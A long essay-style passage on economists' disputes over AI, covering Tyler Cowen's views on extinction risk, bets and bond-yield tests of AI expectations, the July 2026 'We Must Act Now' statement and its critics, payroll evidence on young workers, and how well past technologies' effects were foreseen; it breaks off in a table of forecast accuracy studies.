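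Even so, the claim leaves the choice of speed open. Suppose that the world faces a 0.1% risk of some other catastrophe each year, that AI would remove this risk, and that AI built today would carry a 5% risk of extinction. If a year of alignment research would cut the 5% to 4.5%, waiting a year lowers the total danger, though it also delays the benefits. If a year of research would cut it only to 4.95%, waiting raises the danger. The old stability has gone in both cases. The right speed depends on how much safer a year's delay would make AI, which Cowen's essay does not discuss.

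Mowshowitz made much the same point with the plane. He would not board it, and if told that everyone would have to fly eventually, he would work on airplane safety first. He agreed that nobody could keep the world as it was, and he did not expect anyone to prevent the next generation of models.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* accepted even more of Cowen's case. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and thought a six-month pause would achieve little, because companies would spend it preparing larger training runs. But he denied that the only choices were to halt AI or plunge ahead. During the pandemic, he argued, people quarreled over whether to lock down forever or let the virus spread, when the best policy was to develop vaccines as fast as possible and take modest precautions in the meantime. For AI, he proposed a crash program of alignment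 research and independent auditors who would test powerful models before their release. This plan doesn't require a forecast of what AI will do to society, but it does assume that the research would make progress, and Aschenbrenner himself described the existing work as embarrassing.

Aschenbrenner also argued that Cowen's agnosticism had a poor record. A year before the essay, Cowen had dismissed forecasts that AGI might come soon, and rapid progress followed. The people who had predicted that progress, including the founders of Anthropic, were often also worried about controlling the result. This shows that some forecasts about AI deserve attention, but predicting a model's capabilities is much easier than predicting its effects on the world, so success at predicting capabilities is only modest evidence of skill at predicting effects.

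According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had not reasoned historically or dealt with China. Alexander did ignore China, but Mowshowitz addressed it. He argued that treating an agreement as hopeless would make the race faster and less safe, and that people should state the danger honestly even if America had to race. He imagined, without endorsing the numbers, a 50% chance of extinction if America built AGI quickly and a 75% chance if China built it. Building it quickly would then be the better choice for America, but nobody could call the danger distant.

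Cowen still holds that AI will come whatever people do. In a Free Press column, he recounted being asked in the summer of 2026 what could stop AI or slow it significantly, and answering "Not much". He also wrote that the exact speed would vary with economic and political circumstances. If politics can affect the speed, governments still have a choice to make about it.

### Formal models and market bets

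Since the essay, Cowen has asked people who worry about extinction to put their case in forms that economists can check. On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, he challenged them to produce a mathematical model of the risk. This challenge fits poorly with his agnosticism, because if no one can foresee these futures, a model of them is just another long argument written in symbols. A model would still be worth having, because its makers would have to state their assumptions.

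Economists have since built formal models that weigh growth against extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much existential risk would be acceptable in return for faster growth in consumption ("p(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe). The answer depends on how much people dislike risk and how much they discount the future. Even with logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being without limit, the model implies that society spends far too little on AI safety. This only partly meets Cowen's challenge. The model helps a government decide how much risk to tolerate, but the government still has to find out how much risk AI poses.

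Cowen also demanded bets from people who expect AI to end the world. He argued that they should short the market, which means taking positions that pay when prices fall. Given their other beliefs, he said, this would be hedging, not gambling. But extinction would leave nobody to collect, so a short position helps only if prices fall well before the end. They may not, because an AI that is about to become dangerous may be making companies very profitable.

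The economist Bryan Caplan avoids this problem by paying the worrier first. In Bet On It's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he describes giving Greg Colburn $250, which Colburn will repay as $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the same terms in 2017. For Colburn, the bet is a loan at about 19% a year or more after inflation. If he has no better use for the money, he breaks even if he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is 50%. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years, so he could be sincerely worried and still turn the bet down. Few people who fear AI are pessimistic enough to gain from such a bet, so refusing it is very weak evidence that they aren't worried.

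Cowen was still issuing the challenge in September 2026, when Yglesias (2026) answered it in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. People worried about AI safety had given Yglesias mostly optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or getting a job at Anthropic and being paid partly in stock. Some recommended options that pay off if the whole stock market rises sharply. He explained that they believe AI will transform the world and that this has a real chance of killing everyone. The second belief drives their views on policy, while the first matters more for their investments. Aschenbrenner had said in 2023 that many worried people he knew had bought Nvidia when it was far cheaper.

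Yglesias found it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their portfolios look so much like the optimists'. This similarity is also a problem for the challenge, because a bet that both sides would make cannot show which of them is right about extinction. Cowen's own view of markets also suggests that prices can fall a long way without revealing much about what AI will eventually do. In his summer column, he did not find it particularly worrying that an AI-focused hedge fund had lost $35 billion in two weeks, and he argued that AI would keep growing even if some of the big AI companies went bankrupt.

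### Interest rates as a test

Bond markets offer a test that does not require anyone to accept a bet. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that people who expect to be much richer later will want to borrow and spend now, while people who expect to die have little reason to save. Either belief should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation), yet real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

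A standard formula shows what the test can detect. In its simplest form,

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. The number *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and economists often set it at about 2. If investors came to expect growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, the real rate would rise by 16 percentage points, which nobody could miss. Aschenbrenner's 5% over 20 years works out at about 0.26% a year, and would raise the rate by only a quarter of a point. Low rates are therefore fairly strong evidence, on this formula, that investors do not expect explosive growth soon, but they reveal almost nothing about a moderate risk of extinction.

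Changes in rates have been harder to interpret than their level. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied the yields on US government bonds around the release of new AI models. Their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases when forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for AGI earlier. The simple formula predicts instead that signs of faster AI progress would raise rates, if AI brings faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

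Taken literally, the formula means that an average release made investors expect consumption to grow 0.049 percentage points a year more slowly, or cut their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and an abundance so great that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations. AI might mainly enrich people who own shares, leaving the households that buy safe bonds to expect less, or it might improve the government's finances, making its debt safer. They could not tell which explanation was right.

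Caleb Maresca of New York University has built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If that model is right, low rates are compatible with an enormous transformation, and the original test is much less informative. Yields rose around the release of AI models that anyone can download and fell around the release of proprietary ones, a finding Andrews and Farboodi credit to Björkegren. This also hints that the distribution of the gains matters.

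Cowen's blog has published both sides of this evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced an earlier version of the bond study with the word "No". By July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi had concluded that investors seem to take the possibility seriously, since news about AI moves the price of assets that have no direct connection to it. Neither reading helps much with the dispute over extinction, because the formula treats doom and abundance alike. Even with a clear signal from the bond market, a government could not tell which one investors had in mind.

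### Cowen's positions since

Cowen now makes confident forecasts about AI himself. In May 2026 he told a New York audience that it would not cause mass unemployment and would raise American growth from 2% to 2.5% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). His reason was that 40% to 50% of the economy, including government, universities and healthcare, would be very slow to adjust. He also said the extra growth would bring the national debt down to a manageable level. An extra half point a year would make the economy only about 16% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be, so the benefit to the debt depends on the forecast holding for a long time.

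Cowen's forecast of 2.5% growth is hard to reconcile with his claim that no one is good at predicting even the medium term. He could reply that the forecast is about slow institutions, which he knows well, and not about the technology. But an agnostic should also allow for much higher growth. If he gave just a 5% chance to growth of 20%, and otherwise expected 2.5%, his average forecast would be about 3.4%. A forecast of 2.5% makes sense as the most likely result, or as the view of someone who has practically ruled out the extremes. But someone who can rule out explosive growth knows a good deal about AI's future, and can no longer dismiss arguments about extinction on the ground that nobody knows anything. Cowen also expects government to adjust slowly, which is a problem for anyone relying on governments to deal with AI's effects as they appear.

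Cowen's March 2026 column for The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, repeated the warning that America's enemies would not slow down if America did. But in the ending, which he reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he wrote that the biggest risk comes from whichever government has the most powerful AI, because it might itself become "the bad guy", and that this could be the United States. In 2023 he had counted a longer period of American dominance among AI's main benefits. He now wanted to combine fast development with careful military procurement and some of the anti-war movement's old suspicion of the state. This is not precaution in the usual sense, since it applies to what governments do with AI and not to how fast companies build it. But he has ranked one danger above all the others, and he would have no basis for doing that if he thought every scenario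 equally distant.

Cowen signed "We Must Act Now", the economists' statement of July 2026, but he seems not to have explained why in public, and Axios gave no reason. Its call for steering is hard to reconcile with his 2023 essay. However, it also called for more work on the economics of AI, which an agnostic could support. Axios attributed the statement's wide appeal to wording that the organizers had kept short and vague.

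## The economists' dispute of 2024 to 2026 over steering AI

In July 2026 Cowen signed a statement that reopened an argument Cochrane had started with Acemoglu two years earlier. Cochrane and Acemoglu both accept that nobody can foresee what AI will do to society. Acemoglu wants governments to redirect its development, while Cochrane wants them to leave it alone until a definite problem appears.

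### Cochrane against Acemoglu

In "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", Cochrane argued that governments should regulate a technology only after people have experience with it. He thinks even hindsight is of limited help. In a passage Sooran quotes, he asks whether historians agree on how past inventions changed government, and whether the Industrial Revolution advanced or hindered democracy.

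One of his main examples is printing, in a passage that a managerial economics blog reprinted in *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024). Movable type arguably led to the Reformation, which brought a century of disastrous warfare, but it also made the scientific journal possible and was arguably crucial to democracy. The Catholic Church censored what it could, and nobody at the time foresaw the political consequences. The example suggests that partial foresight can be as bad as none, because a ruler who had foreseen only the wars would have had good reason to destroy the presses, which would also have deprived Europe of scientific journals.

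Cochrane's other reasons concern governments and would apply even if everyone knew exactly what AI would do. He writes that economists who studied telephones, airlines and railroads found that companies used regulation to keep out competitors. When the government deregulated several such industries in the 1970s, he says, the predicted harm to consumers did not follow. He suspects that large AI companies are now using fears about safety against startups and open-source developers. He also warns that regulating chatbots invites censorship, because they are a means of communication.

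The passage by Acemoglu that Cochrane attacked comes from an April 2024 article in Diplomatic Courier, *Are we ready for AI creative destruction?* "Creative destruction" is the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for the way innovations replace older technologies and firms. Acemoglu accepts that relentless resistance to it causes stagnation, but he thinks Silicon Valley has come to celebrate the destruction, which is a harm that policy can sometimes reduce. He wants governments to help the people who lose out. He denies that AI must destroy jobs on a large scale, since it could instead give workers better information and equip them for more complex tasks. He argues that public policy can push AI in that direction if the market does not, as subsidies have done for renewable energy. He ends with the warning about unforeseen consequences, using the example of Facebook, which did not set out to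 fill public debate with extremism and misinformation.

Neither conclusion follows from the shared premise alone. Cochrane has to add that a government's mistakes would do more harm than it prevented. Acemoglu has to add that a government can recognize a better direction for AI without foreseeing where each direction leads. His energy precedent supports this only partly, because anyone can measure a wind turbine's emissions, whereas an AI tool may help workers in one firm and replace them in another. Social media is also an awkward example for him, because if nobody foresaw the damage, it is hard to say what a government would have told Facebook to do differently at the start. That example better supports watching a technology closely and acting promptly once harm appears, which is close to what Cochrane recommends.

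### The statement of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, four economists released "We Must Act Now". They were Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, according to Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*. The text has only four sentences and makes three points:

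1. AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Many people could lose their jobs, but living standards could also rise a great deal.
3. People in economics, government and the technology industry must start at once to study what such AI would do to the economy, and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people and benefiting society.

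More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and within days Axios counted nearly 2,000 signatures. The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to the historian Niall Ferguson on the right. The Decoder also lists the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the Daily Herald names the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They did not agree on a forecast. Platformer noted that in a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth.

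The organizers presented this ignorance as a reason to act. "We are driving in the fog," Cunningham said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release, and the release called for a coordinated effort to bring clarity. (*Fortune* credited the remark to Korinek.) Michael Spence, another Nobel laureate, cited uncertainty about the size and timing of AI's effects as one reason for an "all hands on deck" approach. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, interpreted the statement as people admitting that they can't see clearly and demanding the means to do so.

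That describes only half of the third point. Uncertainty is a good reason to study AI and perhaps to slow down, but it does not show which way to steer. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author, made a similar distinction in The Geek Way. He enthusiastically supported the call to understand AI's economics but refused to sign because of the clause on steering, which he called "upstream governance". Acemoglu considered that clause the most important reason to sign. He said he had helped revise the text after finding he could not sign the first version. Smith guesses that the organizers added the words about steering to win him over, though Acemoglu has not said which words he changed.

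### The objections

Cochrane wrote on X that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". On the Cato Institute podcast he said that economists arguing for regulation should first identify a market failure, meaning a specific reason why free exchange gives a bad result. They should then show that a regulation would correct it, and consider how the regulation might go wrong. In his view, the signatories had identified no such failure. He applied the same test to their call for research, saying that economists were already producing a flood of papers on AI and that nobody had shown what was preventing them from producing more. He wanted governments to "wait and see" and to deal with trouble in the labor market if it came.

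Cochrane also said it was very hard to think of a government that had steered a technology in a way that helped innovation. The host suggested the advance orders for mRNA vaccines, and Cochrane agreed that this was "a great one". A government that promises to buy a working vaccine directs research towards a goal without knowing how anyone will reach it. Signatories could ask for something similar in AI, but while a clinical trial can show whether a vaccine works, there is no agreed test of whether an AI system complements workers.

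Smith's main objection to steering, in Noahpinion, is that Watt could not foresee the effects of steam power. The more general a technology is, Smith argues, the less its inventors know about how businesses will use it. He cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who wrongly expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years. Smith also complains that *Power and Progress*, a book by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, never says who would do the steering, and he imagines "mandarins in a room" judging technologies that do not exist yet.

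Smith doubts that Acemoglu would judge them well. He says many later studies contradicted Acemoglu's finding that companies that buy robots tend to hire fewer workers. He also thinks Acemoglu's prediction that AI would do little for productivity depended on arbitrarily leaving out parts of Acemoglu's own model. These criticisms weaken the case for putting particular experts in charge more than the case for general incentives, which let employers and investors decide how to respond.

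Smith also declined to sign because the statement was vague, and he thought the public would associate him with any detailed proposals the organizers later published. He suggested that today's AI may already be highly complementary to workers, in which case a large intervention would leave them worse off. As precedents he gave the collectivization of agriculture and Mao's "backyard production". Governments imposed those campaigns on whole populations by force, so the campaigns are weak evidence about the effects of a subsidy or a tax credit.

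The economist Brad DeLong reposted Smith's *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026) with comments. He agreed that people should find out who wants to steer AI, and toward what, before they endorse steering it. He also thought "act now to understand" was contradictory, and preferred "Thought first. Rough consensus second. Action third." But he was not sure he would have refused to sign such a slender text. He was unconvinced that the change would take 10 years instead of the usual 30, though he conceded that it might. His order is sensible if there is time for all three steps, but Korinek doubts that there is.

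DeLong also set out what determines whether a technology reduces employment in an industry: how far it cuts the price of the product, how much more people buy as a result, and how much labor each unit still needs. Suppose that AI halves the labor needed to review a contract and the price falls by 30%. Law firms will need as many reviewers as before only if clients order twice as many reviews. If clients order just 50% more, firms will need a quarter fewer reviewers. Nobody can supply these numbers in advance for the whole economy, which supports Smith. But a statistician could estimate them for a single service soon after AI reaches it, well before anyone knows the effect on total employment.

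DeLong's last question was whether the loss of existing jobs, or the diversion of people who would have entered the trade, deserves special concern. That is a question of values, which data cannot settle.

### Taxes and data

Acemoglu's best reply to Smith is that governments already influence the direction of AI, so leaving things alone is not neutral. According to an MIT article on his proposals, US firms pay more tax when they hire people than when they install digital replacements. Suppose a worker would cost $50,000 a year and software that does the same job would cost $52,000. Without taxes, the firm would hire the worker. An 8% payroll tax raises the worker's cost to $54,000, so the firm buys the software even though it costs more before tax.

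A legislature can correct this bias without predicting which inventions will complement workers, because the employer makes the choice after the invention exists. This avoids the problem with Watt and meets Cochrane's demand for a specific failure, although here the failure is the government's. The strength of the bias is uncertain, because workers may bear part of a payroll tax through lower wages, which would make them cheaper to hire than the example suggests.

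However, the argument justifies only taxing software and labor equally. A government that taxed software more heavily than labor would again have to judge how much automation is too much. Acemoglu wants to go beyond equal treatment. He calls steering AI "a first priority" because he sees the pursuit of AGI as, in effect, an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, which he wrote with Johnson, argues that the big AI companies overwhelmingly favor replacing people over making them more productive. This partly answers Smith's question about who would steer, since a few companies already make choices that affect everyone else. But in Smith's view, the companies can't foresee the results of their choices any better than a panel could. Their intention to automate is therefore weak evidence that automation will result.

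The case for collecting data is easier to make. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen write that they do not know whether the patterns they found will accelerate, stabilize or reverse. They give this uncertainty as one reason for measuring continuously, and plan to update their main results every month. Cochrane's policy depends on such data, because a government can't react to job losses it doesn't know about. His complaint about a flood of papers is fair when applied to speculative studies of the distant future, but less fair when applied to payroll statistics.

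Even so, statisticians have to decide what to count. Most studies of AI and employment rank occupations by their "exposure" to AI, and Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five ways of doing this (Lichtenberg). Some record what workers use AI for, while others estimate what it could do. Their results differed most for the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. Under radical uncertainty, the most important effect of AI may also be one that nobody has thought to measure.

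### Uneven uncertainty

Cochrane told the Cato Institute that research on AI's effects concerns things "that nobody knows and nobody can know". In the same conversation, he predicted that more people would gain jobs than lose them, productivity would rise slowly, and people would adapt. The 2024 essay, whose conclusion The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, says that most changes will be for the better and ends with "It's going to be great."

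He could reply that these are general expectations based on history. He says that monks found other things to do when printing arrived, and so did farmers when tractors arrived. One can expect new jobs without being able to name them. That is reasonable, but it gives up part of premise 1 because it treats earlier technologies as a guide to AI. It also leaves open whether AI could do the new jobs, which no printing press or tractor could.

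The historical evidence can also support worries about AI. Cochrane acknowledges that skilled weavers in Britain lost wages to automated looms, though total textile employment grew dramatically. DeLong's main worry about AI is a faster version of what happened to the handloom weavers. The machines made the same cloth as the weavers, so the value of the weavers' work collapsed while the prices of what they bought did not. The episode therefore supports both confidence about the number of jobs and concern about particular groups of workers. A government could prepare to help such groups without knowing which occupations they will come from.

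Smith's exception for security threats is easy to defend. A tester can check whether a model can break into computer systems, and a single attacker could do great damage with such a model. Forecasting employment, by contrast, requires predicting how millions of employers and customers will respond. But this defense narrows the argument from a general claim that nobody can foresee AI's effects to a claim about the labor market.

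Cochrane is more consistent on this point. He considered "unknown unknowns" a greater danger than cyberattacks, but did not think either called for regulation in advance. He reasoned that early airplanes were dangerous too, and nobody required a regulator to tell Orville Wright how to set the flaps. His consistency also means that he passes over preparations against cyberattacks, a threat that people can already describe.

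The signatories are not consistent about uncertainty either. Their statement describes only what AI "may" or "could" do, but Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. By calling for AI to be redirected, they also assume that its present course is worse than some alternative, which is a forecast, however cautiously they phrase it.

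### The evidence on jobs

Opponents of the statement rely mostly on national statistics. Smith observed that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24, Americans aged 25 to 54, and young college graduates were about the same as before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Cochrane cited an unemployment rate of 4.1%. McAfee added that software job postings had risen lately and that median income was still growing. He and Smith also mentioned evidence that companies that adopt AI add more workers than others do. That evidence is hard to interpret because growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI.

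The main evidence on the other side is the study behind the Stanford group's monthly updates, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen revised in August 2026. They used records from ADP, a payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month in firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment with its level in November 2022. They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group.

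Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had it also grown by 10% in the exposed occupations, it would have reached 110% of its old level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is 21/110, or 19%. On the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The first version of the study reported 13%, using a different method. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

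These results are compatible with Smith's. Growth in the less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in the others, so total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%. A national rate can stay flat while young people find it harder to enter certain careers. Employers reduced the number of young workers in exposed jobs by hiring fewer of them, not by firing them, and the rate at which young workers left those jobs fell. Unemployment figures can easily fail to reflect this if the people who aren't hired find work elsewhere.

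Cochrane called the evidence on young workers anecdotal and suggested that many graduates had degrees that prepared them badly for any workplace. The study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is not anecdotal, since it uses payroll records for millions of people, but it gives some support to his suspicion about education. In their preferred sample, employment of young workers fell by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. The gap shrank to 9 points when they accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. It is hard to know which figure to believe. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt educated young workers. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of its effect. Bad degrees cannot be the whole explanation, because the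 gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree.

The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT appeared. By late 2022 their relative position was back to roughly its 2018 and 2019 level, so a simple return to normal should have ended by then, but the decline continued for more than three years. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, also beginning in 2022, which is early for a technology that reached the public only in November of that year.

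The most serious doubt comes from government statistics. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, which was within the margin of error. In the ADP payroll sample, it grew by 13.2 points over the same period. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than typical American firms, and recent changes to how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference. Until researchers can explain the rest, the 19% figure is better evidence about these firms than about the whole country. The group describes its findings as early indicators and does not claim that AI caused the gap.

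The study does expose a weakness in the advice to wait and see. Cochrane has not said how large or how long a fall in hiring would have to be to persuade him that it was time to react. Without such a threshold, anyone can dismiss each new figure as too small or too uncertain, and there is no way to tell whether the policy of waiting has failed.

The findings also bear on whether steering is possible at all. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where people mainly use it to automate tasks from those where they mainly use it for assistance. Employment of young workers was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in use for automation. It was not lower where use for assistance was heavier, and employment of workers in their forties was slightly higher there.

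This gives Acemoglu some evidence that the difference between replacing workers and complementing them matters, though it is only a correlation and Claude itself classified the conversations. But people use the same model for both, so a panel that approved some lines of AI research and rejected others could not have kept one use and prevented the other. Smith's objection therefore holds against attempts to steer invention. It has less force against taxes and other incentives that affect how employers use AI, because a government can adjust those after seeing what each use does.

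## Whether the effects of major technologies have been foreseeable

People have often recognized the kind of harm or benefit a new technology would bring, but have seldom been right about how large it would be, when it would come or how the technology would later affect society. Many people wrote down what they expected of new technologies, and researchers have since checked hundreds of formal forecasts against what happened. This evidence supports a narrower claim than that of Cowen, Cochrane and Smith, who all argue from history, with cases including printing and Watt's steam engine, that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do.

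### Why general-purpose technologies resist prediction

In *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg trace the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects to "innovational complementarity". Improving the technology raises the payoff to research in the industries that use it, and advances in those industries raise the payoff to improving the technology further. A hearing-aid manufacturer, for example, gains more from improving its designs when the computer chips in them are better. Its research budget therefore depends on what it expects from the chipmaker, whose own budget depends on what it expects from every industry that buys chips. A forecaster would have to predict all these decisions together to predict the chip's effects.

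The same theory gives governments a reason to intervene. Suppose a better chip would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $5 million to each of three industries. The chip is worth developing, but a chipmaker that can collect only 60% of the $15 million would earn $9 million, so it will drop the project. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that markets tend to produce too little innovation, too late, and that a large and reliable customer can help, as the US military and space programs did for early chips. The theory supports Smith on forecasting, but it also supports part of Acemoglu's case for intervention. The support is partial because the theory is a reason to encourage innovation in general and doesn't favor tools that assist workers over tools that replace them.

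In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg collected cases in which people missed the uses of an invention that already worked. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs were at first unwilling to apply for a patent on the laser, because light had never mattered to telephone companies. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fiber-optic cable, which sends laser light through glass, could carry 40,000 in 1988, and cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million. To foresee this use of the laser, the lawyers would also have had to foresee better optical fiber, because the fiber of the early 1960s was too primitive for telephone traffic.

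Broadcasting depended on someone imagining a new use for radio. Guglielmo Marconi expected to sell radio to shipping companies, newspapers and navies for private messages between two points. One future leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for public broadcasts, Sunday sermons. But David Sarnoff imagined news and music in every home, and later built a company on the idea.

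These difficulties compound. If a technology's effects depend on five further inventions, and a forecaster has an even chance of being right about each, the chance of being right about all five is about 3%.

Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal. He chose his cases from inventions that became important, which favors stories of people who expected too little. Joel Mokyr, the economic historian who replied to the paper, pointed to cases where people expected too much. Writers of the 1950s expected routine space travel, governments using new technologies to gain total control, and machines that left people without work, none of which had happened by 1996. Mokyr also noted that resistance to inventions adds uncertainty, so a forecaster has to predict politics as well as engineering.

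The timing of a technology's effects is hard to predict even when everyone knows what the technology is for. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) examined why electric motors took so long to make factories more productive. Edison's lamp dates from 1879 and his first central power stations from 1881, but the use of electric lighting and motors did not reach 50% until the 1920s, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, which quotes David. It did not pay factory owners to replace steam-powered buildings that still had years of use left. Rosenberg notes that the early adopters were mainly new industries, such as tobacco and electrical machinery, that were building their first factories.

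Factory owners could not get the full benefit of electricity just by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. As the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains, a steam-powered factory had to crowd its machines around a central driveshaft. Electricity let owners spread machines out in the order of production and run each one only when they needed it, but they had to redesign the building and the work to do so. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) credits the new factory design with much of the productivity surge of the 1920s but argues that technology alone cannot account for its timing.

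Judged by productivity statistics, electricity would have looked disappointing in 1900. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models this pattern as two phases of growth. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall while firms invest in the complementary inputs that a new technology needs, and growth takes off only in the second phase. Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that a technology will never matter.

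Computers had done little for American productivity by 1996, but Rosenberg argued from the example of electricity that their great economic benefits might still lie ahead. His forecast was right, since American productivity grew about twice as fast over the next decade as over the previous two. One success proves little, but it shows that someone who stresses how unpredictable technology is can still learn something useful about the future from history.

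### What people foresaw at the time

In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice, asked the city's ruler to act against the new printing press. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, he complained that printers were ruining the scribes and selling erotic books so cheaply that anyone could buy them. Both complaints accurately described what printing was starting to do. Church leaders soon recognized a larger danger. In 1485 the archbishop of Mainz, the city where Gutenberg had worked, ordered the censorship of religious books translated into German, arguing that ordinary readers would misunderstand them. In 1487, three decades before Luther's protest, Pope Innocent VIII issued rules for licensing printed books.

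Cochrane is therefore right that nobody predicted the Reformation, but some people did predict that print would spread what the Church considered religious error beyond the Church's control. They could not have known how far it would spread. Their foresight also did not help them much, because censors in one territory could not stop printers in another.

People also foresaw some of the effects of steam power. In 1791 the poet and physician Erasmus Darwin, a friend of Watt's, correctly predicted that steam would soon pull barges and drive fast carriages, though he wrongly suggested that it might also carry flying machines. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo abandoned his view that machinery benefits every class and argued that it could hurt workers. The Luddites, skilled textile workers who broke machines at night, had begun acting on the same belief a decade earlier. Other effects were not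 foreseen. According to Rosenberg, planners in the 1830s still thought of railroads as feeders for the canals, and nobody in Watt's time knew that burning coal would warm the planet.

The physicists who worked on nuclear fission came closest to foreseeing a major technology's effects. Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a memorandum for the British government on how to build a uranium bomb. They predicted an explosion equal to thousands of tons of dynamite, and radioactive fallout that would make it almost impossible to use the bomb without killing many civilians. They saw no effective defense and thought the best reply would be to threaten retaliation with a similar weapon, an outline of nuclear deterrence five years before Hiroshima.

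The Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940 estimated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, while the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Predictions about peaceful uses were much worse. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter", which never came. The bomb was easier to foresee because physics determined most of its effects, whereas the future of nuclear power depended on construction costs and public opinion, which nobody could calculate from physics.

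These cases show that some people foresaw some effects, but not that a government could have relied on those people. Historians can pick out the correct forecasts because they know what happened. A minister in 1821 would have heard Ricardo's warning alongside many others that came to nothing. Judging how reliable such forecasts were requires scoring the wrong ones as well as the right ones.

### How formal forecasts have scored

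Four studies have compared past forecasts with outcomes on a useful scale. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined predictions by Americans. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examined a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, had called very likely by 2000. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects from 16 reports. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked predictions from the 1990s of what armies would have by 2020.

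| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | Judges rated it good and timely | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, 10 years ahead or more | Happened close to the forecast date | About 35% |
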